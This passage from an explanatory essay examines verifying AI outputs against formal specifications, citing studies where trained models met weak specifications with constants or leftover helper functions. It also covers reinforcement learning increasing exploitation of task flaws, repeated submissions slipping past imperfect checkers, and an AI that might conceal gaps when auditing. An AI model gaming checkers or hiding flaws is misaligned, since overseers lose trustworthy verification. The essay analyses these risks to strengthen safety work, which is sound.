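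| Was a safer option available? | Only if the agent recorded its alternatives | Investigators can run the world model on other options |
| What should engineers correct? | A false belief or a faulty plan | The world model, the specification or the checker |

The third question can matter more than intent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a degree of blameworthiness that doesn't depend on intention. It starts from how much more likely the harm was under the chosen action than under an alternative, and reduces this figure if the alternative was costly:

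blame = (P(harm | chosen) − P(harm | alternative)) × (*N* − extra cost of the alternative) / *N*.

*N* is a number larger than any of the costs, and a larger *N* gives cost less weight. If the first difference is negative, the blame is zero. Suppose opening the large gate had a 90% chance of ruining the farm, while opening two smaller gates would have had a 30% chance and cost 20 units more. With *N* = 100, the blame is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The full definition takes the highest result over all alternatives.

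The probabilities need not be the agent's own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a doctor who honestly believes that a drug is harmless because he never read its warnings. They would judge him by the probabilities he should have had. An audited world model can supply such probabilities, so checking outputs may provide better evidence about negligence, as long as the model's forecasts are accurate. However, the forecasts may be inaccurate. Dennis and Slavkovik report that the calculated rate at which an ethical robot would rescue a "human" differed greatly from the rate in physical experiments, largely because the modelled arena was unlike the real one.

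Aviation regulators have begun to specify the evidence they want about machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's March 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. The agency asks applicants to define the system's operating conditions, show that the training data represent those conditions, and provide evidence that the trained model performs well on new data. It also asks for explanations for the system's users and for the engineers and investigators who examine the system afterwards.

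An applicant with a checked black box could meet much of this by documenting the operating conditions and the limits the checker enforces. But a certificate that a manoeuvre was safe doesn't explain why the system proposed it, and an investigator may need to know that. An applicant with a BDI agent could explain the choice using the agent's plans and stored beliefs. If a neural network supplied those beliefs, the investigator would still have to ask why, for example, the network reported a clear sky when another aircraft was approaching.

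## Can a specification withstand a system that optimises against it?

Smith's programmer wanted to split 14 into 2 and 7, but the verified program returned 1 and 14. The specification allowed that answer, and the program happened to reach it without searching for a loophole. A hand-written agent fails in the same way. The aircraft agent's 44 plans may contain mistakes, but they stay the same until someone edits them, and nothing in the program searches for gaps in the properties that AJPF verified.

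Developers may train a learned proposer on the checker's verdicts, or let it submit plans until one passes. In both cases, an output that satisfies the specification but defeats its purpose counts as a success, and it may be easier to find than one that serves that purpose.

### Training on the checker's verdict

Developers already train language models against program verifiers, though a verifier enforces only what the specification requires. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), models write a program over many turns and earn a reward based on the share of the proof that the verifier accepts. Training raised the success rate on unseen programming tasks from 66.1% to 93.5% on one benchmark, and from 56.3% to 100% on another.

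*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that a model trained to write verified Dafny programs often earned full reward with very short ones because the specifications were too weak. Some programs returned a constant that happened to satisfy the specification. Others called a helper function that already solved the task and had been left in it by accident. The verifier worked correctly in these cases, so the paper proposes filtering out the faulty specifications before training.

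Training can make such behaviour more common. *SpecBench* (2026) cites a study by Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised the rate at which models exploited flaws in their tasks from 0.6% to 13.9%.

### Goodhart's law and specifications that can be met in full

These are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which people often state as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Suppose a proposer can choose among 1,000 plans. For 990 of them, the score reflects how good the plan is and never exceeds 90. The other ten exploit a flaw in the scoring and get 100. The score is accurate for 99% of the plans, so a proposer that picked at random would choose one of those ten only 1% of the time. A proposer that picks the highest score will always choose one of them.

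Dalrymple and colleagues expect this problem with stand-ins for harm, which may match our judgement in normal situations but differ from it when an AI optimises for them. A specification may therefore need to be highly accurate if the system is good at planning. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) goes further and treats it as inevitable that a model will exploit an imperfect objective under sustained optimisation. On this view, developers must keep improving the checker as the model improves.

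Dalrymple and colleagues respond partly by excluding open-ended measures from specifications, because a system must be able to satisfy a specification completely "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". In the head-on encounter, a rule to pass as far apart as possible would always reward a more extreme manoeuvre. Under a rule to stay at least 500 m apart, gaps of 600 m and 5 km are equally good, so the proposer gains nothing by searching for a wider one.

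This removes one reason to look for gaps but leaves others. The Dafny specifications could also be met in full, but the model met them with a constant. Most proposers have a task of their own, such as running a power grid cheaply. If safety precautions cost money, the cheapest plan that passes will tend to be close to the limit, where a small error in the specification matters most.

### What repetition does to a small error rate

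Suppose that the checker passes one unsafe plan in 1,000 by mistake and that a proposer submits *n* unsafe plans. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one plan passes is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ.

For 1,000 plans, this is 63%. The table also shows the result for a stricter specification that lets through one unsafe plan in 100,000.

| Unsafe plans submitted | One in 1,000 passes | One in 100,000 passes |
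|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% |

A limit of ten attempts across all copies of the system would keep the risk at about 1% in the first column. If the limit applied to each copy separately, a thousand copies could submit 10,000 plans. Attempts during training matter too, because a proposer trained against the same specification may have found a gap before its first official submission.

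A limit on attempts also makes the proposer less useful, since honest proposers often need several attempts at a hard problem. But extra attempts don't make an accepted answer more trustworthy. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of producing a correct program and a 2% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. About 9% of accepted programs (2 in 22) will then be wrong, however many attempts the system makes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied this problem for programs checked by tests. It found that the best number of attempts was often below ten once the harm from wrong answers was included.

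Engineers can also make the specification conservative, so that it rejects everything unsafe and some safe things too. Dalrymple and colleagues mention requiring that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world at all. A safety margin can move a system from the first column of the table to the second, although the specification then rejects more plans. But the margin works only for dangers that the specification covers. For example, raising the minimum distance from 500 m to 1,000 m doesn't protect a third aircraft that the specification leaves out.

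In practice, the checker's errors are unlikely to be independent. If the 1,000 plans are 100 variations on each of ten ideas, and the checker treats all variations of an idea alike, the chance that at least one plan passes falls from 63% to 1%. But if one variation passes, the other 99 will too, so the proposer has found a method it can use again.

Feedback from the checker makes it easier to find a plan that passes. If a plan must meet ten yes/no conditions, a proposer that guesses blindly will succeed about once in 1,024 attempts. If the checker reports which conditions failed, the proposer can succeed on its second attempt. Counterexamples supply this kind of information, which is a large part of their value to honest engineers. Operators could withhold the details from an untrusted proposer, but the proposer would then be slower at finding good plans too.

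### How often specifications are wrong

Researchers can measure whether a specification withstands a system that optimises against it in verified programming, where they can run the specification against examples with known answers. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) starts with a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the user might want 1, 2, 3, 4, or 1, 3, 4 with both 2s removed. A proof can show that a program does one or the other, but only the user can say which is right.

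The weakest possible specification is "true", which every program satisfies. In a less obvious example from *SpecRL* (2026), a specification for finding the largest number in a list accepts any sufficiently large number, even one that is not in the list.

Experts can miss such gaps. Lahiri describes a specification, written by GPT-4, for a program that finds the elements common to two lists. It requires that

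*x* in result → (*x* in first list ∧ *x* in second list)

and that the result contain no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it. Replacing the one-way arrow with ↔ closes the gap, because every common element must then appear in the result.

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI writes the specification for a faulty program. They collected 903 C programs that people had submitted to programming contests and that gave wrong answers. They gave each program and its task description to three language models, without saying that the program was wrong, and had each model write a specification. Because the programs were wrong, verifying them against a faithful specification should fail.

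| Model | Specifications with valid syntax | Judged faithful to the task | Let the wrong program pass | Of these, adopted the program's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 235 | 33 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 222 | 83 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 513 | 219 | 69 | 36 |

Each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the programs. The true figure may be higher, particularly for GPT-5.5, because the automatic method could not classify 303 of its specifications. The researchers had also switched off the models' extended reasoning.

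The last two columns matter most for safety. When a wrong program passed, it was more often because the specification reproduced the program's error than because it was too weak to expose it. Even the best rate, 33 in 727 or 4.5%, is far above one in 1,000. If each wrong program independently had that chance of passing, there would be an even chance that at least one of 15 got through. The contestants who wrote these programs were also trying to solve the problem, not to fool a verifier.

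Other results are more encouraging. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write specifications for 581 tasks from the contest site Codeforces, with tools for testing their drafts. The best agent, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every hidden test for 77.8% of the tasks. Two other leading models managed 51.1% and 57.8%, and three open models managed between 21.5% and 25.5%. Newer models may well do better.

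Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, used 164 simpler tasks and the proof assistant Rocq. The best model passed all the checks on only 28% of the tasks. Invalid syntax caused 36 of its 118 failures. In the other 82, an AI could not prove that the specification accepted every correct answer. Those specifications may still have been correct, because the same AI could prove this for only 30% of the reference specifications written by experts. Specifications that did accept all the correct answers almost never accepted wrong ones, so weak specifications are not inevitable, at least for small, well-defined tasks.

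### Finding the gaps

One way to test a specification is to alter a correct answer and check whether the specification rejects the result. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the common elements are 2 and 3. Deleting the 3 gives a wrong answer that the faulty specification accepts, which exposes the missing requirement. *Spec-Harness* (2026) proposes measurements that show which part of a specification is too weak or too strong, so that an AI can revise it. Lahiri notes that the alterations should resemble real mistakes by people and AI systems. If the proposer searches for gaps in the specification, the alterations would also have to include answers that such a search might find.

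Codeforces provides something close to this, because contestants try to break one another's programs with unusual inputs. Agarwal and colleagues used these attacks as tests. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote specifications that accepted everything they should in 76.6% of tasks, but the figure fell to 57.8% when they also had to reject invalid inputs and wrong answers. In nearly one task in five, the specification accepted everything it should but also accepted something it should have rejected.

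Asking a language model to review the specification is less reliable. When the same model judged its own work, it approved 49 of the 191 specifications in which the tests had found a definite error. It could still write a correct Python program for 153 of 187 tasks where its specification was wrong, so its mistakes did not come only from misunderstanding the problems.

People can help if the questions are simple enough. The TiCoder system generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. Lahiri reports a study of 15 professional developers in which the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short programs, and TiCoder doesn't ask users about inputs on which all the candidates agree.

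Wang and colleagues had the model work out the requirements from the task description before it saw the program. On its own, this made almost no difference on the faulty programs. Adding rounds of revision with feedback from the verifier raised the success rate from 25% to 29%, but for GPT-5.5 the revisions slightly reduced the number of successes. Feedback may lead the model to change the specification to fit the faulty program, because that is one way to make verification succeed.

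### Where each approach puts the definition of harm

Harm is much harder to specify than the common elements of two lists. Dalrymple and colleagues call it a vague predicate, because people disagree about borderline cases. For example, a robot that helps a frail person out of bed may bruise them if it grips firmly, or let them fall if it grips loosely.

A BDI programmer might write a rule that stores the belief "harmful" when the force of a robot's grip exceeds a set limit. AJPF could then prove that the robot never lifts anyone while it holds that belief. The proof would still be valid if the limit were wrong or the programmer had forgotten about falls. In this approach, the code that supplies the belief defines harm, as it did for the car agent's belief "safe" and the emergency pilot's ranked concerns.

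Guaranteed safe AI puts the definition of harm in the specification, which must classify every outcome in the world model, including bruises, falls, missed meals and a gradual loss of independence. People can inspect and criticise the definition in one place, but it has to cover far more outcomes, and the proposer can search them all for one it gets wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider having a neural network learn the concept from examples, but a strong proposer might find cases that the network misjudges. Learning from people's choices is also a problem because even unlimited data usually fit several accounts of what people want. A narrower specification is often safer. For a self-driving car, engineers can require a minimum distance from other road users without defining what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly.

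They also point out that most approaches to AI safety need a formal specification of some kind. BDI agents need one too, but a fixed program can work with a less accurate specification because it doesn't search for errors in it. This protection is incomplete, since other people may search for them. A fraudster could discover the invoice agent's £500 limit and send bills just below it. The protection also weakens if a learned component supplies the agent's beliefs or plans.

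### How much trust in the AI remains

Under ARIA's current plan, people must carefully audit the specifications and assumptions, where Ammann expects trust to concentrate. The programme is funding tools that reveal edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that a small team can oversee a much larger number of AI agents. It also studies how the people affected could decide what level of risk is acceptable, because no tool can decide that for them.

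Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could also help audit specifications by criticising them and producing cases where two candidates differ. People can use such a case without trusting the system that found it. If an AI points out that the empty list satisfies a specification, for example, anyone can quickly confirm it. But people have no comparable way to check an AI's report that it has found no more gaps, because a system that searched badly or concealed a gap would give the same report.

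As Ammann admits, the help people can get from AI therefore still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is. ARIA is monitoring whether alignment methods keep working as models become more capable, and whether it should assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

The claim that nobody needs to trust the proposer is sound when people can state the whole requirement themselves. For Sha's sorting program, for example, the result must contain the same items in the right order, which leaves no loopholes to find. The claim is much weaker for a robot in someone's home, where the specification will probably be incomplete and AI systems may have helped to write it. People would then want evidence that the proposer is not looking for gaps, but checking outputs was meant to make such evidence about its aims unnecessary. Having one system write the specification and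 another satisfy it would reduce the danger, provided that they don't miss the same problems and that the first never sees the second's work.
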